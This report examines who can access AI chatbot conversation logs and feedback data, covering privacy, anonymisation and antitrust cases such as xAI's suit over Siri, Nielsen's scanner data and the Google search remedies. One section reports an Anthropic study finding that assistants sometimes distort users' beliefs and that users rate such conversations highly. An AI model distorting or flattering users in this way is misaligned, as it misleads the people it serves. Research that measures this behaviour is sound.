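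These settings also affect what anyone can learn from the logs. People who discuss an illness or a divorce may well be more likely to turn training off, so the conversations a company keeps for research may underrepresent the most sensitive ones. Deleting conversations soon after they happen protects users, but it prevents even the company from studying how someone's conversations change over a year.

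None of these terms gives outside researchers a right to see chats, but they do let a company share chats with its suppliers. Google tells Gemini users that some of its human reviewers work for other firms. A contractor at an annotation vendor may therefore read conversations that university researchers studying the same assistant cannot.

### Two studies only the companies could run

In September 2025 OpenAI published *How People Use ChatGPT*, written by a team under its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, with the Harvard economist David Deming. The team sampled more than a million conversations and had language models sort the messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher read them. The sample left out people who had refused to let their chats be used for training, users who said they were under 18, and deleted chats. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to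 73% a year later. About 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, or roughly 340 million a week at the July 2025 rate.

OpenAI published totals, percentages and the instructions it gave the classifying models, but no ChatGPT logs. The team tested the classifiers by comparing their labels with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had agreed to share. Outsiders can repeat that test, but they cannot check whether the classifiers work as well on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which may differ from the ones people agree to share.

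Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues, used a model to search about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The model flagged a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, 10 million conversations a day would include about 7,700 such cases.

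The team also found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk of this kind. A company that trained on these ratings alone would therefore reward some of the behaviour it most needs to avoid. This is some of the best available evidence on what is wrong with user ratings, and Anthropic could produce it because it holds both the ratings and the text. It released only rates, summaries of groups of similar conversations, and invented examples, so nobody outside can reread the flagged chats to check whether the model classified them sensibly.

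OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for outside researchers have offered free or discounted use of the models rather than access to users' logs. The nearest thing to an exception is a set of 1,250 interviews about people's work, which Claude conducted and Anthropic published in December 2025 with the participants' consent. Interviews made for publication are useful for studying attitudes to AI, but they cannot show how an assistant responds to a user in distress. To study that, small research groups still depend on users who donate their own chat histories, as the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study did.

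### What anonymisation can and cannot do

Companies have a good reason not to publish raw logs. In August 2025 Forbes reported that more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's assistant, had become searchable on Google. Users had pressed a share button, apparently without realising that it made their chats public. Some of the chats contained medical questions or passwords.

The usual first step in anonymising text is to remove names, addresses and account numbers. Software can find most of these, but it easily misses an identifying sentence such as "I'm the only midwife on the island". In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, through her searches about her town and people who shared her surname. A long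 chat usually reveals more than a list of searches, because people explain their circumstances to get a better answer.

Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues examined WildChat in 2024 and found identifying details in places a filter might not check, including 48% of translation requests. People had pasted in whole letters and messages, some about other people who had not consented. The team also found detailed accounts of sexual preferences and drug use that a tool for finding names and numbers would not flag.

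Published statistics can carry much stronger protection. The standard definition, differential privacy, compares what a company would publish with and without one person's data. For any possible result, it requires that

P(result with her data) ≤ exp(ε) × P(result without her data)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105, so a reader learns very little about whether she is in the dataset.

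A company can meet this requirement for a simple count of users by adding random noise. At ε = 0.1, the noise would change the count by about 10 on average. That hardly matters if 50,000 users mentioned suicide in a week, but it would make a count of five useless. Researchers also can't use a count to judge whether the assistant replied well, because it doesn't include the replies.

A secure facility would suit that researcher better. She could read conversations on a computer controlled by the company or a public body, and take away only her results, after staff had checked them. She might still recognise a neighbour from a conversation, so the arrangement depends on contracts and penalties as well as software.

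Courts have already forced OpenAI to accept something similar. In a copyright suit by the *New York Times* and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers' lawyers and experts may use the logs only for the case, but they gained access to twenty times as many conversations as LMSYS-Chat-1M contains. A university that wants to study flattery has no comparable way to request access. Privacy therefore justifies limiting who reads the logs and what they take away, but it doesn't explain why no researcher can read them at all.

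### Do more users make a better assistant?

xAI's complaint describes a "continuous feedback loop": more users write more prompts, the company trains a better model on them, and the better model attracts more users. If the loop is strong, an early lead in users can become permanent. Each of its links needs separate evidence, because a company might collect prompts without learning much from them, or improve its model without winning anybody over.

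Chai Research, a small company whose app lets people chat with invented characters, has used feedback from its users to keep more of them. In 2023 William Irvine and colleagues there trained a reward model on signs that users were engaged, such as whether they kept talking, and used it to choose among several possible replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and over 30% more users came back. An app can hold people's attention without helping them, so this is better evidence that feedback keeps users than that it makes an assistant good.

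More data also brings diminishing returns. When Stiennon's team at OpenAI trained reward models on people's choices between summaries, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Going from 32,000 comparisons to 64,000 therefore raised accuracy as much as going from 16,000 to 32,000, but required twice as many new comparisons. At that rate, a company with 32 times as much data as its rival, or five doublings, would have a reward model about 5.5 points more accurate. The rival could close that gap with a model about eight times as large, because each doubling of model size added about 1.8 points. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, since the people judging the summaries agreed with one another only about three-quarters of the time.

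Having more users may help most with unusual requests. Tobias Klein and colleagues compared Google with Cliqz, a small German search engine, and found that Cliqz did about as well on common searches but clearly worse on rare ones. The same may be true of assistants. A few thousand conversations are probably enough to learn how people like their emails written, but they may not include anyone in the early stages of a manic episode. If so, the largest companies have the greatest advantage in the rare, dangerous cases that safety researchers most want to study.

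An assistant that remembers a user's job and family may become more useful to her with every conversation without becoming any better for anyone else. This would make her reluctant to switch, even if the company never trained on her chats. In 2019, Patrick Bajari and colleagues found a similar pattern in Amazon's sales forecasts. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, though by less and less, but adding more products to the data did not improve them in the same way.

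The Chinese company DeepSeek is a large counterexample. In January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, although DeepSeek had far fewer users than ChatGPT. DeepSeek trained R1 largely with rewards that a program could check. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also learned from ChatGPT's answers, which would have let it benefit indirectly from OpenAI's users. Even so, R1 showed that a laboratory can catch up in checkable subjects without a large stock of its own conversations. It is weaker evidence about tact and judgement, where the loop is more plausible.

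### What xAI claimed about the iPhone

Apple and OpenAI announced in June 2024 that Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, would be able to pass questions to ChatGPT. xAI and its sister company X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, on 25 August 2025. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple had 65% of the American smartphone market and OpenAI at least 80% of the chatbot market, while xAI's Grok had only a few percent.

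According to the complaint, ChatGPT was the only chatbot to receive "billions of user prompts" from hundreds of millions of iPhones. xAI said the arrangement had denied it a significant number of prompts and kept it too small to improve as fast as it could have. It also accused Apple of ranking rival apps lower in its App Store and delaying their reviews. Apple's alleged motive was fear of "super apps", which combine messaging, payments and other services and could make the choice of phone matter less. The plaintiffs asked for billions of dollars and an order to end the arrangement.

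The lawsuit is unusually direct in claiming that conversations are an input rivals need. The claim's weakest point is that OpenAI could not train on all of them. When Apple announced the integration, it said that OpenAI would not store requests from people who used ChatGPT through Siri without an account. OpenAI's normal terms applied only to users who connected their ChatGPT accounts. xAI's argument therefore depends more on the number of users who connected accounts, which the companies have not published, than on the total number of prompts.

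The number of prompts also looks small next to ChatGPT's other traffic. At 18 billion messages a week, ChatGPT would receive 10 billion in about four days. If the iPhone had supplied 10 billion usable prompts in all, they would have added about 1% to a year of ChatGPT's messages.

But the iPhone prompts could have been worth much more to xAI than to OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI already had 936 billion usable prompts, a year's worth at that rate, and xAI had 20 billion. If prompts followed the same rule as Stiennon's comparisons, 10 billion more would improve OpenAI's reward model by less than 0.02 points and xAI's by about 0.6. Diminishing returns weaken the claim that the deal gave OpenAI a decisive advantage, but strengthen the claim that it deprived a small rival of something useful. Still, 0.6 points is a modest gain, and xAI would have got all 10 billion prompts only if Apple had replaced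 ChatGPT with Grok rather than offering both.

xAI's own account of Grok causes another difficulty. The complaint says that Grok won few users "despite accolades about its superior features". If Grok was already better with a small fraction of ChatGPT's prompts, then prompts were not what it lacked, and habit or ChatGPT's fame would explain its small share better. xAI could answer that Grok would have been better still, but that is harder to prove.

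### The defence that the deal was not exclusive

Apple and OpenAI argued that no agreement stopped Apple from adding other chatbots to Siri. xAI said it had asked for an integration and been refused, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). Both statements can be true if Apple was free to add Grok but chose not to. OpenAI would then have been the only lab to receive Siri's prompts, even without a promise of exclusivity from Apple.

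The difference matters more in law than in economics. A contract that ties Apple to one supplier can be unlawful if it closes off enough of the market. A company's decision not to work with someone is a refusal to deal, which American courts rarely forbid. In the worked example of an exclusive sale, a laboratory would pay extra only for a promise it could enforce. When the integration was announced, neither company was reported to have paid the other for it. That fits Apple and OpenAI's account reasonably well, although a place on every new iPhone would itself be worth a great deal to OpenAI.

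Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case on 13 November 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025) reports that he said his brief order should not be read as a judgment on the merits, and that he left disputes of fact for later. He has therefore not decided whether the deal was exclusive, whether prompts are essential to competing, or whether xAI lost any prompts.

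The trial was originally due in October 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements* (2025). On 14 September 2026 xAI, by then part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, asked the court to dismiss its claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI. xAI gave no reasons in the filing, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). OpenAI urgently asked to see the settlement because its terms might undermine the remaining claims (Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). If Apple had agreed to add Grok to Siri, for example, OpenAI could have argued that nothing had ever prevented Apple from doing so. The court refused because it found the settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust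 Settlement Terms*).

A jury in Fort Worth will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). In May 2026, a California jury rejected Musk's separate claim that OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission. Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, notes that OpenAI has called the Texas case part of a pattern of harassment. That accusation, even if true, does not settle whether the iPhone's prompts mattered.

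### Whether Siri now admits other assistants

Apple released a rebuilt Siri to the public on the day xAI dropped its claims, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). There had been rumours that users could add chatbots besides ChatGPT, but Apple left this feature out of its June announcement (Pritchard, *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, 2026). The new Siri app answers questions itself by default and lets users switch quickly to ChatGPT (Mendes, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, 2026).

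Apple's software is more open to other assistants than the announcement suggested. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) describes private code, found by an independent programmer, that lets Claude appear in Siri the same way the built-in ChatGPT extension does. Apple has therefore built a way to add other assistants, but only Apple can switch it on, so it does not yet give Anthropic or xAI any prompts. The code supports the defence that Apple was free to add rivals, but it does not show much about whether Apple was free to do so in 2024.

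The change in Siri's default models may matter more than the choice of extension. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its new models on Google's Gemini technology and run them on Apple's devices and private servers. If Siri answers most questions with these models, neither OpenAI nor Google would receive those questions, and access to the iPhone's prompts would be less valuable to every laboratory.

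European law could open Siri without requiring a rival to prove harm. The Digital Markets Act, which places duties on the largest platforms, covers virtual assistants, but Constantin points out that the European Commission has never designated one. In March 2026, European broadcasters asked the Commission to consider assistants such as Siri. The next month, the Commission concluded in a published review that the law was well suited to AI and did not need amending.

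None of these outcomes would give small research groups access to the conversations. If xAI wins, it may receive damages and perhaps an order that limits OpenAI's arrangements with phone makers. With Apple out of the case, the court could not easily order Apple to open Siri. A university without an assistant to put into Siri would gain nothing from either remedy. It might gain more from the trial itself, because both sides will have to argue about how much a stream of prompts improves a model, and OpenAI's internal estimates could become public for the first time.

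### Meta and rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of its WhatsApp business service to exclude companies whose main product is an AI assistant, while keeping its own Meta AI in the app. OpenAI, which said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, had to withdraw in January 2026. Italy's competition authority had been investigating Meta AI's place in WhatsApp since July 2025, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while the case continued. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month, and in February 2026 it told Meta it intended to impose a similar order. Meta then offered to readmit rivals in Europe for a year for a fee. Both authorities were mainly concerned that rivals would lose access to WhatsApp's users. The Italian authority came closer to xAI's argument when it opened its case, warning that Meta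 AI could become more useful as it drew on what each person had told it, which would tie people to it. But that warning was about Meta AI learning about individual users rather than training on everyone's prompts, and the Commission's public announcements did not list lost conversations as a separate harm.

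## Earlier antitrust cases about exclusive data

Courts decided disputes over exclusive data long before chatbots existed. The closest precedent for a forum that sells its votes to only one laboratory is a Canadian case about supermarket checkout data. Two American cases, one about car dealers' records and the other about Twitter messages, show how much harder it is to challenge a company that refuses to supply data at all.

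### Nielsen and the supermarket scanners

Canadian grocery chains used checkout scanners to record the product, price and time of each sale. Nielsen, a market research company, bought these records and sold manufacturers reports on how each brand, size and flavour was selling. The chains collected the data for their own use. According to the 1995 *Reasons for Order* of the Competition Tribunal, Canada's specialised competition court, supplying the data to Nielsen cost them little more than copying it, so they could have supplied a second research company for almost nothing.

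From 1986, Nielsen had exclusive agreements for data from every major Canadian grocery chain, usually for five years. Information Resources, Inc. (IRI), Nielsen's main rival in the United States, could not start a Canadian service without this data and complained to the official who enforced Canadian competition law.

IRI had proposed exclusivity first. In the mid-1980s it offered to build a scanner service with Canadian retailers, who would give it their data exclusively and share the revenue. Nielsen responded by signing Canada Safeway, a chain whose data any national report needed. IRI gave up, and Nielsen signed the other retailers. Nielsen's payments to retailers rose by more than 500%, although it knew it could not use the scanner data for several years. The Tribunal concluded that Nielsen was mainly paying to keep the data from others.

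The first contracts were all due to expire within a few months of each other in 1991, which would have let a newcomer sign several chains at once, so Nielsen set out to stagger the expiry dates. Its Canadian president wrote that a competitor would then have to "invest in significant payments before he had a revenue stream". Suppose a national report needs data from five chains and one contract expires each year. A newcomer would have to pay the first chain for four years before it could sign the fifth, and by then its first contract would be close to renewal.

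Under two contracts from 1994, a chain could sell its data to others, but Nielsen would then pay it less and take back part of an earlier payment. A newcomer would have to cover that loss before the chain gained anything from the sale. Nielsen could set the loss as high as it liked, so the Tribunal treated these contracts as exclusive too.

Nielsen also committed customers to long contracts. Contracts of three years or more covered 29% of its revenue from manufacturers overall, but at least 43% of its revenue from manufacturers that already dealt with IRI in the United States.

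### Whether other data could replace the scanner data

Nielsen argued that manufacturers could track sales in other ways. Auditors could count a shop's stock every 60 days, warehouses could report their shipments, and a panel of households could scan their purchases at home. If these methods were good substitutes, the contracts tied up only one of several sources.

The Tribunal looked at how buyers used each kind of data. Scanner data showed weekly sales of each item, so a manufacturer could tell whether a week's discount had worked. Nielsen's panel of about 6,000 households was too small to show how one flavour sold at one chain. Its scanner sample of about 450 shops covered the purchases of some two million households.

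Buyers' behaviour also suggested that household panels and scanner data were not substitutes. Most customers of Nielsen's household panel also bought its scanner reports for the same products, and Nielsen kept paying large sums for exclusive scanner data after it had launched a modern panel. The Tribunal therefore defined the market as tracking services based on scanner data, and Nielsen had 100% of it.

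This evidence would be weaker in a case about feedback data. Laboratories mix many datasets because more data usually helps, so a laboratory that buys both forum votes and paid comparisons may not need either. The amount it pays to keep a dataset from its rivals is stronger evidence.

### Nielsen's defence

Nielsen said it had needed exclusive contracts to avoid being locked out by IRI. The Tribunal replied that a company cannot justify becoming dominant by saying a rival might have done so instead. In any case, signing Canada Safeway had been enough to stop IRI, yet Nielsen went on to sign everyone else.

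Exclusivity can sometimes be justified because it lets a buyer recover an investment that others would otherwise exploit for free. Nielsen's only evidence of such an investment was a video and a form letter encouraging retailers to improve their data. Some retailers worried that a second buyer would make leaks harder to trace. But those retailers could choose to sell to one buyer without promising to do so, and the buyer would then pay only for the data, not for exclusivity.

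Nielsen's best argument was that anyone could bid for the data each time a contract expired. Ralph Winter, an economist who testified for the government, answered that a single supplier usually earns more than two competing suppliers put together, so the incumbent can afford to outbid a newcomer. The same reasoning explains why the exclusive sale was profitable in the worked example of two laboratories. When one retailer asked for bids on both exclusive and non-exclusive access, Nielsen offered about twice as much for exclusive access. However, it made these bids during the litigation and may have chosen them with the case in mind.

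Winter's argument assumes that the two suppliers sell similar products. If IRI had won one chain's data and Nielsen had kept the rest, each would have held a different part of the national data, and the argument would not have applied. The Tribunal recognized this problem and considered Australia, where research companies had divided the chains' data among themselves. The number of suppliers there had still fallen, apparently because merging the different samples cost more and produced worse reports.

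A laboratory can combine feedback datasets more easily. It can train on one forum's votes this year and add another's next year, and the first set is useful in the meantime. A new laboratory therefore has a better chance of entering the market piece by piece than IRI had.

### What the order required

The Competition Tribunal found that the contracts had substantially lessened or prevented competition. Its *Consolidated Order*, issued the same day, stopped Nielsen from enforcing its exclusive clauses, signing new ones or paying retailers for exclusivity. For two years, Nielsen also could not require retailers to give it any better terms they gave a competitor. Manufacturers could leave their tracking contracts, and any that Nielsen signed in the following 18 months, on eight months' notice without penalty.

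Nielsen also had to supply past data. Manufacturers compare this December's sales with last December's, so a newcomer with only current data would have had little to sell for its first year. If a chain that had not kept its old records told Nielsen to hand them over, Nielsen had to give the newcomer 15 months of them. The newcomer had nine months to ask. It paid half of what Nielsen had spent on cleaning the data, and the full cost of supplying it and of disguising which shops were in Nielsen's sample. If several newcomers asked, they split the cleaning and disguising costs.

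Only companies that offered, or might offer, a scanner-based tracking service had these rights, so a university economist who wanted to study food prices could not use them. Nielsen could even have signed a new contract that barred a chain from supplying universities, as long as the chain could still supply Nielsen's competitors.

The Tribunal acknowledged that its order might not produce competition, because retailers could still choose to deal with only one buyer. It thought they were unlikely to do so once Nielsen could no longer pay them for exclusivity. IRI had also promised not to sign exclusive contracts of its own.

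### Authenticom and the car dealers' records

American car dealers keep their sales, repair and stock records in software licensed from a few companies. In 2017 CDK had over 40% of this market and Reynolds and Reynolds about 30%. Authenticom used dealers' passwords to copy the records, then organised them for companies that make apps for dealers. Reynolds had always forbidden such copying, but CDK allowed it until 2015, when it closed its system, citing security breaches. That year the two companies promised not to help outsiders get into each other's systems. Each also let the other's data service take data from its system.

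Prices rose sharply, according to testimony cited in *Authenticom, Incorporated v. CDK Global, LLC*, a 2017 ruling by the federal appeals court in Chicago (the Seventh Circuit). In 2011, one app maker paid Authenticom and another independent company $30 to $35 a month for each dealer. Reynolds charged $247 for a similar service at the time, and $893 after the agreements. Another app maker said CDK's price for an identical service had risen from $160 to $735.

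Authenticom sued over agreements between CDK and Reynolds, and in July 2017 a trial judge ordered the two companies to let it back into their systems while the case continued. The appeals court cancelled that order in November. Because the lawsuit was about the agreements, a judge could suspend them but could not make either company do business with Authenticom. Suspending them might not have helped much, because nothing in them required CDK or Reynolds to block outsiders from its own system.

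The court did not decide whether the agreements were lawful. Authenticom settled with Reynolds in 2022, and car dealers' settlements with CDK and Reynolds totaled about $130 million, according to Law360's *In Re: Dealer Management Systems Antitrust Litigation*. In January 2025 CDK agreed to pay $630 million to app makers who said they had paid too much for data, but it denied wrongdoing (Scarcella, 2025, *Auto Tech Firm CDK Reaches $630 Million Settlement*).

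Bloomberg Law's *CDK Global Inks $630 Million Deal in Auto Vendor Antitrust Suit* (2025) reports that the app makers would have sought $490 million in damages at trial. Federal law triples damages for winning plaintiffs, so a complete victory could have brought them $1.47 billion. A settlement sets no precedent. Still, overcharged customers in this dispute received a great deal of money, while the company that wanted a court to restore its access lost the order it had won.

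A 2019 Arizona law requires the software companies to let dealers share their records with outsiders the dealers approve. The companies asked the courts to suspend the law, but a federal appeals court refused in 2021, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Denial Of Preliminary Injunction Against Arizona “Dealer Data Security Law”*.

### PeopleBrowsr and the Twitter feed

PeopleBrowsr analysed what people wrote about products on Twitter. It paid Twitter more than $1 million a year for the "firehose", a feed of every public message. In July 2012 Twitter told PeopleBrowsr that the feed would stop on 30 November and that it could instead buy data from two resellers, Gnip and DataSift. According to The Next Web's *PeopleBrowsr sues Twitter over Firehose access, gets injunction* (2012), PeopleBrowsr replied that the resellers offered only a small fraction of the messages and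 that Twitter had told them not to supply it.

PeopleBrowsr said it had built its business on Twitter's promises to keep its data open. Twitter answered that the two companies had signed a one-year contract, which either could end on 30 days' notice after that year, and that Twitter had done so (Research Live's *PeopleBrowsr wins temporay injunction against Twitter*). A California state court ordered Twitter to keep the feed running for the time being.

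PeopleBrowsr avoided federal antitrust law and relied partly on California's unfair competition law, which can reach conduct that "significantly threatens or harms competition" even if it breaks no antitrust statute. Twitter moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claim was really a federal one. In *PeopleBrowsr, Inc. et al v. Twitter, Inc* (2013), Judge Edward Chen of the Northern District of California disagreed and sent it back to state court without deciding whether Twitter had broken the law. He also noted an earlier state ruling that conduct federal antitrust law expressly allows cannot count as unfair, so PeopleBrowsr might have faced the narrow federal rule again in state court.

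PeopleBrowsr defined the market as "Twitter Big Data Analytics", and no court tested that definition. If one company's messages count as a separate market, that company controls the supply by definition. Twitter could have replied that people who study brands also use surveys, blogs and other social networks.

Twitter and PeopleBrowsr settled in April 2013. PeopleBrowsr kept the direct feed until the end of the year and then had to buy it from a reseller (Firstpost, *Twitter settles dispute with analytics firm over data access*, 2013). In April 2014 Twitter bought Gnip, which left DataSift and a Japanese company as the only independent resellers of the full feed (Griffith, *Social data as a business is dead. Long live big data services*, 2014). The resellers that Twitter had offered PeopleBrowsr as an alternative needed Twitter's consent to sell the feed, and Twitter cut off DataSift in 2015.

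### The test for exclusive contracts

A court that examines an exclusive contract usually asks four questions.

| Question | Nielsen's contracts |
|---|---|
| Does the company that benefits have market power? | It was the only supplier of scanner-based tracking in Canada |
| How much of the supply does the contract tie up? | Data from every major grocery chain |
| How long does it last, and can the parties end it early? | Usually five years, with staggered renewals |
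| Is there a good business reason for it? | The Tribunal found none |

American courts have asked similar questions since the Supreme Court's *Tampa Electric* decision of 1961. They seldom condemn a contract that ties up less than about 30 to 40% of the market, and they worry less about contracts that either side can end within a year. Canada's competition authority now counts data advantages and "learning by doing" in its draft guidelines for assessing market power, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Competition Bureau of Canada* (2026). This would help a plaintiff who argues that a laboratory's lead in users makes it hard for rivals to catch up.

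### The test for refusal to deal

When no contract prevents a company from supplying a rival, American law almost never forces it to do so. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its rival lift tickets, even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company because it had abandoned a long-standing, voluntary arrangement and given up sales, apparently to weaken a smaller competitor.

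The Court limited this exception in *Trinko* (2004), a case about rivals' access to Verizon's telephone network. Verizon had never voluntarily sold that access, which telecommunications law required it to provide. The Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the limit of antitrust liability. It feared that forced sharing would discourage companies from building things worth sharing and would leave judges to set the prices.

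The European Union's rule is somewhat wider. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice said that a dominant company must grant access only if refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the company that asks, the refusal has no objective justification, and access is indispensable. The newspaper could instead use the post or sell through shops. To show that it could not build its own network, it would have had to prove that a second network would be uneconomic even for a publisher as large as the owner of the first. By that standard, a small laboratory could not win merely by showing that it cannot afford annotators.

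*IMS Health* (2004) concerned a copyrighted map that divided Germany into 1,860 areas, which IMS used to report pharmaceutical sales. Drug companies had helped design the map and were used to it, so a rival found it hard to sell reports arranged in any other way. The Court said that refusing to license such a copyright is unlawful only if the licence is indispensable, the refusal has no objective justification and would eliminate all competition in the market for the reports, and the rival intends to offer a new product that customers want.

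In 2025 the Court relaxed the indispensability condition for some platforms. Google had refused to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. Because Google had built Android Auto for outside developers to use as well, the app's owner did not have to show that access was indispensable. This less demanding test might also apply to a forum that invites outsiders to build on its data, but probably not to a laboratory's private logs. However, the ruling was about making an app work with a platform and may not extend to handing over data for training.

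### A forum that sells its votes to one laboratory

Suppose a large advice forum grants one laboratory exclusive use of its votes for five years, and a rival laboratory sues. The rival should challenge the exclusive contract. If the forum had refused to sell to the rival without promising anyone exclusivity, an American court would almost certainly dismiss the case. Apple and OpenAI relied against xAI on the same distinction between an exclusive contract and a refusal to sell.

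The result would depend most on what other data could replace the votes. Suppose the forum supplies 10 million pairs of ranked answers a year:

| Data that could do the same job | Total pairs a year | Share tied up |
|---|---|---|
| The forum's votes only | 10 million | 100% |
| Votes on other forums as well | 25 million | 40% |
| Paid comparisons and ratings from assistants' users as well | 100 million | 10% |
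| AI feedback as well | 1 billion | 1% |

The rival has a serious case in the first two rows and a poor one in the last two, although the contract is the same in all four. If the laboratory had signed similar contracts with the other forums, the 40% would be 100%.

Economists often define a market by asking whether a single seller of the product could profitably raise its price by 5 or 10%. If the forum sold to eleven laboratories at 100 each, it would earn 1,100. If it raised the price to 110, it would still earn 1,100 after losing one laboratory, but only 990 after losing two. Copies cost almost nothing, so serving fewer buyers would save the forum almost nothing. If two or more laboratories would switch to paid comparisons, those comparisons belong in the same market as the forum's data. The test can mislead when the price is already at a monopoly level, because a further increase may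 then push buyers to poor substitutes that they would ignore at a competitive price.

A laboratory can also test directly whether paid comparisons can replace the forum's votes. It could train a reward model on each, with the same budget for both, and see which better predicts people's choices in new conversations. The votes might be easy to replace for questions about code but not for questions about grief. A court would then have to decide whether advice on personal problems is a separate market. The first laboratory has probably run such experiments already, and in a lawsuit the rival could demand the results.

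If the laboratory has 60% of assistant users and the votes would have helped a rival catch up, the contract probably harms competition. If it has 5% and needs the votes to challenge the leader, the contract may increase competition. The contract's five-year term is as long as Nielsen's usual one, and votes about current products or recent models would lose much of their value before it ended. The laboratory would have a better justification for exclusivity than Nielsen if it had paid for the voting system that produced the data, though a shorter exclusive period might be enough to recover the cost. Protecting users' privacy would be a weaker justification, since the forum could deal with only one buyer without promising exclusivity.

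The rival could instead ask the first laboratory for a copy of the votes. In the United States, that laboratory would have no duty to share them if it had never sold them to anyone. In Europe, the rival would have to show that the laboratory was dominant and the votes were indispensable. The last two rows of the table would defeat that claim, and the second row probably would too.

### Why a university usually has no claim

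The same contract could prevent a university from studying whether the forum's voters reward flattery. The public may lose something important, but antitrust law protects competition between suppliers because competition gives buyers lower prices and better products. If ten laboratories still compete hard, blocking the study does not count as harm to competition.

Proof that the contract had shut out a rival laboratory might not help either. Under American federal antitrust law, someone who sues for damages must have suffered an injury to their "business or property", and the Supreme Court held in *Brunswick* (1977) that the injury must also result from the loss of competition. The rival laboratory can meet that requirement because it lost sales, and so can its customers if they paid more for assistants. A university that could not publish a paper usually cannot meet it, though it would have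 a better argument if it competed in the same market, for instance by selling evaluations of AI models.

A university would have its best chance of recovering antitrust damages as a customer that was overcharged. It need not be a business to sue. In 1906 the Supreme Court let the city of Atlanta recover what it had overpaid a cartel for water pipes. If two data companies illegally agreed not to compete, and a university paid one of them $150,000 for a licence that would otherwise have cost $50,000, the law would triple the $100,000 overcharge to $300,000. Expert economists alone could easily cost more than that, so the university would probably have to join other buyers in a class action, as the app makers did against CDK. It would also need to have bought directly from one of the companies, because federal law generally bars damages for overcharges passed down through a reseller.

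A university that was refused a licence has paid no overcharge. It could ask a court to strike down the exclusive clause, but it would still have to show harm to competition. If it won, the forum could sell it the votes but, as Authenticom discovered, probably would not have to.

Canada may now be more open to such a case. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Competition Bureau Canada Comments 2026* (2026), private parties face a lower threshold for bringing cases to the Tribunal, and since 2025 the Tribunal has also been able to order payments to them. The Center, which favours restraint in competition enforcement, worries that private plaintiffs' interests may differ from those of consumers. The Tribunal can also hear a private case on public interest grounds, even if the conduct did not harm the applicant's own business. A safety group could use this route to challenge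 an exclusive data contract if it could prove that the contract had harmed competition.

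## The Google search judgment: ordering a company to share user data

American courts seldom make a company share data with a rival, but they have more freedom to do so once they find that the company broke antitrust law. In December 2025 a federal court ordered Google to give competitors some of the records it uses to improve its search engine, including what people typed and which results they clicked. OpenAI can probably get this data, but a university almost certainly cannot. The order is the closest American precedent for making an AI laboratory share its users' feedback.

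### How default deals brought Google the data

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. Google was paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers, including Apple and Mozilla, to make it the default search engine. These deals also brought Google data, because when someone searches with the default engine, Google receives the query and the clicks, and its rivals don't.

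In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the deals were exclusive in effect and that Google had used them to keep its monopoly illegally. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, his opinion on the remedies, gives these figures for the United States, apart from the payments:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Google's share of searches in 2009 | 80% |
| Google's share in 2020 | 89.2%, and nearly 95% on mobile devices |
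| Searches made through defaults covered by the deals | About 50% |
| Google's payments to its distribution partners in 2021 | More than $26 billion |

Google's advantage was greatest for unusual searches. One analysis covered 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Microsoft's Bing over seven days. People entered 93% of them (about 3.4 million) only on Google and 4.8% (about 178,000) only on Bing. A search engine that has never received a phrase has no clicks showing which page people found useful. Witnesses said that a new search engine could answer about 80% of queries fairly soon, but that the other 20%, mostly rare ones, were much harder.

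Mehta described a loop much like the one xAI alleges for chatbots, but with clicks instead of prompts. The extra users also attracted advertisers, and Google spent part of the ad revenue on the next round of default deals.

Google says that people simply preferred its search engine. According to a summary of its May 2026 appeal brief by PPC Land, a marketing news site, Mozilla made Yahoo the default in Firefox in 2014, but users drifted away from it and Mozilla later returned to Google. Google also says that Microsoft offered Apple all the advertising revenue from Bing searches, but Apple still expected to earn less than it did from Google.

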